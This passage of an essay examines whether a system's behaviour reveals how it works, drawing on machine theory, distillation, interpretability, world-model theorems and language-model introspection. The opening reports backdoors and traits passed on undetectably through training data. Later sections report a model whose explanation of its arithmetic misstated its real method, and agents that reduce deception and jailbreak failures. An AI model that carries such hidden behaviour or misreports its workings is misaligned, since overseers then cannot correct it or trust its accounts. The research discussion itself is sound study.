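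How the numbers carry the preference is still unclear. Tang and colleagues made lists in which each number appeared as often as in the teacher's lists but in random order. In one family of models these still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the effect, and in another 5 to 36 per cent. Earlier experiments had found that shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) takes this as a sign that the data holds something like a fingerprint of the teacher's particular weights. Both may be right about the models they studied.

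Animals are a harmless example. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites experiments in which students also acquired abilities and *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a specific trigger. The first row applies to a company that trains its next model on the outputs of its last one, starting from the same weights. Its staff could read all the training data without finding what caused the new model to pick up these traits.

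### Why behaviour doesn't settle the mechanism

The mathematician Edward Moore studied a simpler form of this problem in 1956. He considered *sequential machines*, which have internal states and take one input at a time. Each input can move the machine to a different state, and the output depends only on the current state. An experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the outputs but can't look inside the machine.

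Suppose two boxes each have one button and one light. Box A has a single state and never lights up. Box B counts the presses and lights up on the thousandth. Somebody who has pressed a button 999 times and seen no light can't tell which of the two boxes it belongs to. One more press would settle that, but there could be a third box that lights up on press 1,001. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, there are other machines that would have given the same results but will behave differently later. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) gives the short proof, which is that you can always add states to a machine that fits the record so far.

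The proof works only if there is no limit on the number of states. If you know that a box with one button has at most ten states, ten presses are enough to tell whether it will ever light up. Counting the starting state, those presses produce a sequence of eleven states, so at least one must appear twice. From then on the box can only repeat itself, so if it hasn't lit up yet, it never will.

*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes how engineers check a box against a known design. With a standard method, each extra state that the box might have beyond those in the design multiplies the number of tests by the number of buttons. With two buttons and twenty possible extra states, the number of tests increases about a millionfold. A device with one kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits, so knowing the limit is no practical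 help with a computer.

Even if we knew everything a system does, we could not be sure how it works. Box C might switch between two states at every press and never light up in either. It would always behave exactly as Box A does, but it would work differently inside.

### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it works. He imagined a machine built to pass Turing's test, in which a judge types messages to a hidden person or machine. Its programmers make a table of everything the judge could type first, with a sensible reply to each. For each reply, they add everything the judge could type next, and so on until the table covers the full length of the test. The machine then only has to find the conversation so far in the table and print the next line. Block thought this machine would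 have no intelligence at all, even though it could converse as well as its programmers.

The table would be very large. If the judge types 500 characters in five minutes and has, on average, two sensible choices for each, there are 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, possible conversations. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. For an hour at the same speed, there are about 10¹⁸⁰⁶ possible conversations.

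Many critics have therefore replied that no such machine could exist, so we can't learn anything from it about real ones. Philopedia's *Blockhead Argument* summarises the usual answer, which is that Block was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were nothing more than behaving intelligently, that would have to be true of impossible machines as well.

Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different questions. Block's example shows that the same replies can come from very different processes. But a real machine that can keep up an hour's conversation with anybody can't be looking up its replies, because the table would be too large. Its behaviour is therefore good evidence that it works out its replies somehow, but much weaker evidence about how it does so.

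Another objection, from Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism*, does not concern the table's size. Ben-Yami argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its inner processes. If he is right, Block gave the wrong reason for denying that the machine is intelligent, but two systems with matching outputs could still differ inside.

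### Two networks that draw the same skull

Real neural networks can differ in this way too. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a point's position and gives the colour there, so the picture shows everything the network does.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from a set of 15 and letting the program vary them. It drew a skull, though nobody had set out to breed one. The researchers converted this network to a standard layered form and gave a second network the same architecture with new random weights. They then distilled the first network into the second, using the usual gradient method and with the first network's output available for every input. The second network learned to draw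 what looks like exactly the same skull.

The researchers could also display each unit's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and later units build on it, with separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network makes the mouth taller or shorter, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorts the picture in ways unrelated to faces.

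Kumar and colleagues compare the trained network to badly organised software, in which copies of the same routine are scattered over many files. Such a program may work perfectly and still be hard to change. A network learns by changing its weights, so if a small change turns one plausible face into another, it should be easy to teach the network new faces. But if almost every change spoils the symmetry, it will have to learn each new face nearly from scratch. Two models with the same test scores could therefore differ greatly in how well they learn something new, which matters to anyone who wants to improve a copy.

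This is weak evidence about large language models. The networks are tiny, and the article is openly a position paper meant to start a discussion. Its main comparison covers one picture, with two more in an appendix. Its evidence from a language model includes a small test of GPT-3, an old model from 2020, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers three times out of three but failed three times out of three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. The bred network also had an unusual history, since people kept choosing pictures that looked like something, which may have favoured networks that vary in sensible ways. But the skull example does show that matching a system's output completely is not enough to reproduce its structure or the ease with which it can change.

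### Whether a copy can pass its original

Like an emulation, a student trained only to match its original is penalised for any difference, even an improvement. But a student trained on the average of several networks can do slightly better than a typical one of them. Hinton's team trained ten speech-recognition networks from different random starting weights. Each identified about 58.9 per cent of short stretches of sound correctly, and their averaged predictions were right 61.1 per cent of the time. A single student trained on those averages scored 60.8 per cent, slightly below the group. Averaging helps because the networks make different mistakes. If three advisers are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time.

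*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) notes that a student sometimes outperforms even a single teacher with the same architecture. These gains are modest, and going far beyond the teacher requires some way to check whether the student has done better.

To build its Go program AlphaGo, Google DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from games played on the internet. The network picked the human move 57 per cent of the time. DeepMind then had a copy of it play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting the weights to favour moves from games it won. This copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the network that had only imitated people. DeepMind also added a search program to look ahead, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four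 games to one.

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It started with random weights and the rules, and learned like this:

1. For each position, the network gives a probability *p* to every move and an estimate *v* of who will win, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A search uses these to explore how the game might continue, and produces better probabilities, π.
3. The program plays a move chosen from π, and goes on until the game ends with a result *z*, which is +1 or −1.
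4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss (z − v)² − Σ π_i ln p_i, plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large.

The sum in step 4 is the cross-entropy from distillation. The network is still trained to imitate a teacher, but the teacher is now the same network using search to look ahead. Once the network has learned to pick the search's moves without searching, the next search starts from a stronger network and finds better moves.

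After three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day of training.

Imitation had to be combined with a score that didn't depend on the teacher and a way to produce better moves than the student would make unaided. Both are unusually easy to get in Go, because the rules determine the winner and a computer can play millions of games against itself. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answers, and DeepSeek trained R1 largely by rewarding correct ones. Once R1 existed, small models learned more by imitating its solutions than by trial and error. But imitation could not have produced R1, because DeepSeek had no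 teacher that good to copy at that stage.

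## What it takes to understand a system, and how to test for it

Someone who distils a chess program gets a new program that plays well, but may have no idea how it chooses its moves. It is hard to say exactly what that person lacks, because "understanding" covers several abilities, and people can have some without the others.

### Three accounts of understanding

In 1982 David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which people can understand a system that processes information. At the *computational* level, for example, a shop's till adds up prices. At the *algorithmic* level, it might add them column by column from the right, carrying digits. At the *implementation* level, it does this with gears or transistors. The shopkeeper may understand only the first level, and a mechanic who replaces worn gears only the third. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could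 a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, want to understand the brain at all three levels, whereas brain emulation mostly requires the third.

The philosopher James Woodward holds that explaining something means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. His 2003 book *Making Things Happen* ties these questions to interventions, in which somebody changes one factor and leaves the rest alone. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one, so the barometer doesn't explain the storm.

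In his 2007 essay *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky proposed testing your knowledge by asking whether you could regenerate a piece of it if it vanished from your mind. If you had only memorised Pythagoras's theorem, you would lose it for good, but if you knew enough geometry, you could prove it again. The test becomes stricter as more disappears. If you forgot that the theorem existed, you would have to notice the pattern before you could prove it.

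### Five tests and a thermostat

These accounts suggest five tests of whether someone understands a system. An old-fashioned thermostat is simple enough to try them all on. It contains a strip made of two metals, one that expands more than the other when warmed. As the room heats up, the strip bends away from an electrical contact and the boiler stops. As the room cools, the strip straightens until it touches the contact and the boiler restarts.

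| Test | Question about the thermostat | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour in new conditions | What happens if someone leaves a window open in January? | The boiler runs for longer |
| Predict the effect of an intervention | What if someone mounts the strip back to front? | The boiler stays off in a cold room and on in a hot one |
| Repair a fault | Why does the boiler never stop, however hot the room gets? | The strip has probably stuck to the contact, so free it or replace it |
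| Make an intended change | How could the thermostat keep the room cooler at night? | Add a clock that moves the contact further from the strip at bedtime |
| Rebuild from principles | How could someone make a thermostat without a metal strip? | Use something else that changes with temperature, such as a gas that expands and pushes a switch |

The tests generally get harder from top to bottom. Someone who has lived with the thermostat for a winter could answer the first question without seeing the strip. But an electrician could pass the third test by fitting a new thermostat and still be unable to answer the second. The last test depends on Marr's upper two levels, because the hardware is different but the job is the same.

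A person with a spare thermostat can pass the first two tests without knowing how it works, by opening the window or reversing the strip and watching what happens. With enough spares and patience, trial and error will also fix faults and lead to some improvements. The tests therefore measure understanding only if we also count how many trials a person needs.

### A radio and a microprocessor

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined researchers buying many identical radios and shooting them with metal particles to see which damaged parts went with which symptoms. They would learn that the music stops without a certain wire, and would eventually have a full catalogue of parts and connections. But a radio with every part intact and in the right place can still fail because its adjustable parts are out of tune. A trained repairman could fix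 that fault, but the catalogue would not help the researchers fix it.

Lazebnik was criticizing research on how cells die, and biologists still make the same complaint. *A dynamical perspective*, an article on gene activity in single cells, describes a field that has plenty of data but in many cases still lacks a satisfying account of how genes regulate one another.

Jonas and Kording actually tried a similar exercise on the 6502, the early microprocessor that hobbyists had simulated from a map of its transistors. They studied the simulated chip as if it were a brain, recording the state of all 3,510 transistors while it started up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

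Jonas and Kording already knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, since computer science students learn it. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then adds numbers or moves them between small stores called registers. Its adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead anyone to this explanation.

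| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors into types by their wiring | Several types, including one that stores data between steps | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't show how it computes |
| Disable each transistor in turn | 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two and 186 for only one | There is no "Donkey Kong transistor"; each belongs to a general-purpose circuit such as an adder |
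| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few responded strongly to particular levels of brightness | None of the five examples had a direct role in setting the brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that looked much like a brain's | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Check whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
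| Reduce all the activity to six underlying patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | What the chip does with the data it reads |

Most of these findings were true, and some would have looked impressive in a paper about the brain, but they would not have helped much with the harder tests. If one transistor is faulty, someone who has a working simulation but doesn't know the design might have to replace up to 3,510 transistors, one at a time, to find it. If they knew what each module should produce, they could ideally rule out half of the remaining transistors with each check and find the fault in about 12. The difference is much greater for an intended change. If a new feature requires altering three particular transistors together, someone who doesn't know the design has about 7 billion sets of three to try.

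Comparing a chip to a brain may be unfair, because brains have many kinds of cell and often keep working after damage. Jonas and Kording also watched only the start-up of each game, whereas a neuroscientist would normally design a task to isolate one ability. They accept that disabling transistors would have taught them far more if they could have controlled which instruction the chip was running. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their present approaches. The study is good evidence that complete data is not enough to understand a system, but weaker evidence about what neuroscientists could learn from cleverer experiments.

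### Whether a complete copy brings understanding

Kording now wants to build a simulation of a worm like the one he already had of the chip. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) argue that neuroscientists usually begin with a hypothesis about something like decisions or feelings, and that nearly all such hypotheses are wrong because the brain has hundreds of regions, thousands of cell types and perhaps millions of types of molecule. They would prefer to measure the parts and how they interact, then simulate the whole, as engineers do with chips.

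Boyden and Körding propose starting with the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers would stimulate some of its neurons with light while recording how the others respond, then map the molecules and wiring of the same animal. They would do this with many worms and combine the measurements into one model. To check the model, they might remove an ion channel (a pore that lets charged particles into a cell) from it and compare the result with a real worm that lacks the gene for that channel. Boyden and Körding hope that scientists will eventually test drugs on the model and that students will learn from it.

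A model that passed these checks would pass the first two tests, since anyone could run it and see what happened. It would also make trial and error much easier. A fast enough simulation could silence every pair of the worm's 302 neurons, which takes 45,451 trials, and every set of three, which takes about 4.5 million. But the neurons can be on or off in about 8 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so somebody would still need ideas about which ones to try.

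Boyden and Körding compare their plan to physics, where knowing how semiconductors behave led to the microchip. But chip designers also knew what they wanted chips to do, and invented registers and adders to do it. Someone studying a worm has to discover what plays those roles, if anything does. The 2017 study found this hard even with a perfect simulation, though it also described the map of the chip as the crucial first step. The two articles are compatible if a full copy is mainly useful for testing explanations that people have thought of themselves.

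### Understanding the recipe

Researchers can already record and change everything inside a trained neural network, as Boyden and Körding want to do with the worm. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) suggest looking for understanding in a network's architecture, objective and learning rule, which fit on a few pages and which students grasp in an ordinary course. Nobody can explain in comparable detail how the trained weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

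Lillicrap and Kording believe that people can only really understand short descriptions, so their argument is about how far a skill can be compressed. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No one has found a short list of rules for playing Go well. When they wrote, researchers could not easily compress networks that classify photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the world is full of arbitrary detail. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, and no general principle implies either fact. A system with human abilities has to store a vast number of such facts, so no complete description of it can be short. The training recipe is short because the facts come from the data.

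The recipe is useful for the last two tests, since anyone who has it can retrain the network with changes or train another from scratch. As Lillicrap and Kording point out, a trained network alone is of little use beyond the task it already does.

But people who know the recipe may know little about the particular network it produced. In some training runs, a network seems only to memorise its examples for a long time, then abruptly becomes good at ones it has never seen, which is called *grokking*. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a researcher discovered it after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a run. During grokking, the network usually becomes simpler inside, as if a compact rule had replaced a long list of answers. The architecture, objective and learning rule stay the same throughout, so nobody can tell from them whether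 the network has memorised the answers or found the rule.

The argument about compression also applies better to everything a network stores than to each thing it does. No short rule generates the numbers in a telephone directory, but anyone can understand how to look one up. A network might likewise store millions of arbitrary facts and use a simple procedure to retrieve them. Researchers have already explained some procedures in language models. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may one day find a language for describing trained networks compactly, or that future AI systems may understand networks that people cannot.

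Having both the recipe and a full record of the network doesn't settle whether someone understands it either. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and the entire training history, and treats what would count as understanding them as an open question.

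### Many explanations of one small network

An explanation that fits a network may not be the only one that does. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out which algorithms trained networks have learned. They often look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's units and connections that can produce some behaviour without the rest. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such explanations are unique, using networks so small that a computer could check every possible circuit.

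One of these networks had learned XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There is more than one way to work this out:

- A or B is true, but not both.
- A is true without B, or B is true without A.

The answers are always the same, but the intermediate steps differ. Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits in the network, each of which computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, which assigned different logical steps to its units. The researchers also worked in reverse, choosing two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when the units' values were altered. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

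Increasing the size of the networks' two hidden layers from two units each to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Networks that had learned several logical tasks at once had fewer interpretations, but training on more than four tasks did not noticeably reduce the number further.

XOR is an extreme case, because two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, which leaves few chances to expose a wrong explanation. A language model's behaviour is much more varied and might rule out more wrong explanations. But the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies the same issue in language models that have already had their main training, using questions in ordinary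 language.

Some of these explanations might fail a stricter test. A circuit that can do a job alone isn't necessarily the one the network relies on. If a network contains two separate circuits for XOR, disabling one may not change its output. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* cites earlier work on language models in which backup parts took over when researchers disabled the main ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to also account for the parts it leaves out.

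They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. For practical purposes, it may be enough that an explanation predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. That is reasonable for conditions somebody has checked. Outside them, two explanations that have always agreed may start to differ, like Moore's boxes, which behave identically until someone presses the button once more. Anyone planning a large change to a network would then need to know which explanation was right.

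### What a competent agent must know about its world

The systems themselves may also need some understanding, since a machine that is good at many tasks presumably has to know how its surroundings behave. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that a robot can react directly to what it senses and use the world as "its own best model". People often sum up a theorem that Ashby and Roger Conant published in 1970 as "every good controller of a system must have a model of it", but the theorem shows only that some best controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A controller that always does the same thing could qualify.

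Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a result closer to the slogan. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to judge their risks well she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The theorem says that if an agent makes a good decision after any of a large set of changes to its environment, given that it knows what has changed, somebody could reconstruct an approximate model of the causes and effects that matter to its success from its decisions alone. Better decisions make the model more accurate. The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not itself affect the environment, and the result can fail in rare, finely balanced cases.

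In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an agent whose actions do affect its environment and that pursues many goals instead of coping with many changes. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of an action's outcomes in a given state never change. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between such sequences. If the agent achieves these goals nearly as often as the best possible agent would, its choices reveal the probability of every outcome of every action.

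For example, suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70 per cent of the time. It can either press a red button and then try to have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and try to have it open more than *k* times. When *k* is 6, blue is the better choice, with a 65 per cent chance of success. When *k* is 7, red is better, with a 62 per cent chance. A robot that always chooses well will therefore switch from blue to red as *k* goes from 6 to 7, and an observer who sees only its choices can infer from the switch that the door opens about seven times in ten.

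More demanding goals reveal the probabilities more precisely. If the true probability is *p*, and the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *p* at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, this is about 7 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and about 2 points for goals of 1,001 steps. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error.

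Brooks may still be right about simpler agents. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent which cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model of this kind. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended their theorem about more capable agents to those that choose partly at random and to environments that they can't fully observe. The extended theorem also holds for agents that are good at far fewer goals than the original required.

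In these theorems, saying that an agent has a "model" means only that the information is present in its choices, where somebody could extract it. Richens and colleagues point out that the agent may not use this information to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. A lookup table with the right action for every goal would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. Richens and Everitt nevertheless write that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean having learned a causal model. In that sense, an agent can understand its environment well enough to act on it without being able to explain anything.

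An agent can also model its environment without modelling itself. In both theorems, the agent is a rule for choosing actions, and the model describes what those actions lead to. We can work out from the robot's choice of buttons how often the door opens, but not how the robot compares one goal with another. A second robot with entirely different circuits could make the same choices, which would reveal the same 70 per cent. Likewise, a tennis player has to predict where the ball will go but doesn't need to know anything about her neurons.

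The theorems could apply to self-knowledge if the agent's surroundings included its own code or weights. If the agent could reliably edit a copy of itself, stored in a file, to achieve a wide range of goals, its choices would have to contain information about what the edits do. But the theorems assume the agent already has this skill and don't explain how it could acquire it. They also assume that the agent's way of choosing stays fixed, so they don't directly cover an agent that edits itself while running.

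## Whether a system must understand its own design to improve it

A tennis player can ignore her neurons because she isn't trying to redesign them, but a machine that tries to improve itself seems to need to understand how it works. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel named "one absolute prerequisite" for an intelligence explosion, which is that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, must become smart enough to understand its own design.

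### What the claim requires

The understanding Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind is roughly that of an AI researcher. Their machine can think analytically and imaginatively about how to improve intelligent systems, and in their account the intelligence explosion starts when it "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". A machine that could only run a household wouldn't be enough, because progress would still depend on how well and how fast people could think.

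They expected an AGI to be able to do this because it would have every human intellectual ability, and by then at least some people would understand AGI design. The argument has the same gap as Good's, because the makers might have scanned a brain or trained a network without understanding the result. If the makers had trained a network, it follows only that an equally able machine could understand the training code.

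Loosemore and Goertzel also considered the objection that a machine's software might be too complex for the machine to improve. They replied that it could leave its software alone and develop faster hardware. A machine running a thousand times faster would do 2.7 years of thinking in a day, which they would count as an explosion. Building faster hardware requires an understanding of chips, so on their own account a machine doesn't strictly need to understand its own mind for an explosion to happen. At most, it needs that understanding to achieve greater "depth of thought", which they considered harder than increasing speed.

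Igor Aleksander set a much higher standard by demanding complete self-knowledge. As Chalmers summarises it, the designers would also need a complete cognitive psychology, meaning a full account of how their own minds work. Presumably a machine designing its successor would need one too.

Chalmers answered that the theory could come after a brute-force emulation, once people could experiment on it, and that artificial evolution and machine learning might take a route quite different from the human one. The point about emulation doesn't fully answer Aleksander, because a faithful copy only matches human intelligence and he was talking about exceeding it. The point about learning is stronger, because AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human Go player although nobody had a complete theory of how people play Go. Aleksander could say that nobody designed AlphaGo Zero's way of playing, but then his claim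 limits only what people can work out in advance, not what they can make.

### What a language model could know about itself

A language model could understand its own design in several senses, because different people and processes produced different parts of it.

| What the model could know about | How it could find out | What it could do with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Its training code | Read the files | Change the architecture, objective or data and train a successor |
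| The software around it | Read the files | Rewrite its tools and instructions |
| Its weights as a mechanism | Study the network with interpretability tools, or perhaps sense its own internal states | Trace a fault to its cause, or plan a change inside the network |
| Its behaviour | Run a copy and record the results | Decide what needs fixing, and check whether a change worked |

A model can be skilled with training code and software without understanding its own weights. A laboratory can give it the weight files to read but can't explain them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the company's researchers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

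### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

That article describes an attempt to find out how one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, works out that 36 + 59 = 95. The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activity in the network that correspond to something recognisable, and traced how they affected one another. They found two paths working at the same time:

- One path estimates the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
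- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

If the estimate is right to within five, the answer must be 95, because no other number that close to 92 ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But when they traced the sum in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Nothing in the model's training required its explanation to match its method. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, and learned to add by having its weights adjusted until its answers were right.

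The researchers could also use their own account to change the model's answers in a way that nobody could have planned from the model's explanation. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in about 1960, so the model in effect added 36 to 59 and predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

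Anthropic says that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. But researchers have found unusual ways of adding in other models too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, including separate ones for the last digit and the tens digit. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) presents evidence that GPT-J and two other models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them much as one adds hours on a clock, where five hours after nine is two.

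Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku made mistakes in arithmetic and had to fix them itself. If it trusted its own explanation of how it adds, it would look for a fault in a carrying step that the network doesn't seem to have. But it could write a program that generates a million sums with correct answers, and use them to train a successor. It could also add a calculator to its tools. Neither solution requires knowing how the network adds.

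### Whether models can sense their own states

Models might have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack. In an early test, *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did better than a second model trained to predict the first from records of its behaviour. However, models struggled to predict their own longer outputs, such as stories.

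Other tests have been less favourable. When researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes both results and calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

A model can also produce a convincing description of its inner life by imitating what people write about theirs. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got round this by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its answers changed to match. Anthropic first published the study in October 2025. A typical trial went like this:

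1. Record the network's activity when someone asks it about bread, and subtract its average activity for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the bread pattern to the network's activity while it answers. In control trials, add nothing.

To succeed, the model had to report detecting a thought before it mentioned bread, and then identify the thought correctly. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. The production models never falsely reported a thought in 100 control trials. To check whether the patterns simply made the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey also injected them during unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. It didn't answer yes any more often.

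Later studies disagree about how far this ability extends. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that a general shift in the outputs could fully explain apparent success on yes-or-no questions. Its smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, could still identify which of ten sentences the researchers had altered, but only when the alteration came in an early layer. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models often detected an injection but misidentified it, naming common, concrete words such as "apple".

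*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced some of the machinery behind these reports. In the model studied most closely, Google's Gemma 3 27B, certain features produce the answer "no" by default, and injecting a thought activates other features that suppress them. Before its final stages of training, the model could not detect injected thoughts. It claimed to detect one about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Experiments with another model suggested that the ability comes from training on pairs of better and worse answers.

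But Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight models from seven families, and none did better than chance at reporting whether he had altered its computation. One always gave the same answer, but its confidence varied enough to distinguish an altered run from an unaltered one about 65 per cent of the time. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour, but the model hardly ever reported it more often than in matched controls, and the only excess was 2.2 percentage points. These studies used different models, alterations and controls, so their results don't directly contradict Macar's.

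A model may need little self-knowledge even to report correctly on its own activity. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the network activity of the language model OLMo 3 for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was. They also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the network's activity.

| Stage of training | Classifier correct | Model correct |
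|---|---|---|
| Early | 98.3% | 11.1%, the same as chance |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The model's score fell to 37.7 per cent when the researchers made the alteration six layers later. The classifier also did better than chance on untrained networks with random weights. An alteration therefore leaves an obvious trace, and a model could learn to report it without wider access to its own computation.

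Even the best of these results would be of limited use for self-improvement. A model that detects an injected thought about bread has some information about its state at that moment, but not about which weights produced that state or what would happen if they changed. To find that out, it would do better to study a copy of its network from outside, with the tools human researchers use.

### Automated research on alignment failures

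Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents could reduce another model's *alignment failures*, the ways it behaves contrary to its makers' intentions. Examples are deceiving users, flattering them (*sycophancy*), or giving in to a *jailbreak*, a prompt that tricks the model into breaking its rules. The agents, which ran on Claude, proposed training methods and data for the target model. They had to improve its scores on several safety benchmarks at once without doing much damage to its general abilities.

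The agents reduced all ten of the failures they worked on. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the target model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. For example, a model that started at 60 out of 100 would reach 94 with the agents' method and 68 with the human researchers' method.

The best methods also worked on a benchmark the researchers had held back, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the target. Starting the agents with ideas from experienced researchers did not improve the results.

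Anthropic attributes the result on deception to "iterative testing". The extra tests are good evidence that the agents had found more than a trick for passing particular benchmarks, but they aren't good evidence that the agents knew why their methods worked. Still, language models are trained on a great deal of text about training models, so the agents' first proposals were probably much better than random changes.

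The comparison with human researchers can't show whether the agents understood why their methods worked or found them by trial and error, because a team that can run more experiments may win without having better explanations. One test would be to ask the agents to predict the result of each experiment before running it. Another would be to limit the number of experiments. If agents with five attempts did nearly as well as agents with 500, the agents with five would probably have a good idea of why their methods worked.

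In an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents to study how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. They report that the agents outperformed human researchers. The agents in both projects worked on how to train a model, so they could contribute to recursive improvement if a laboratory used their methods to train the next agents, even if none of them understood its own network.

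### What improvement without understanding costs

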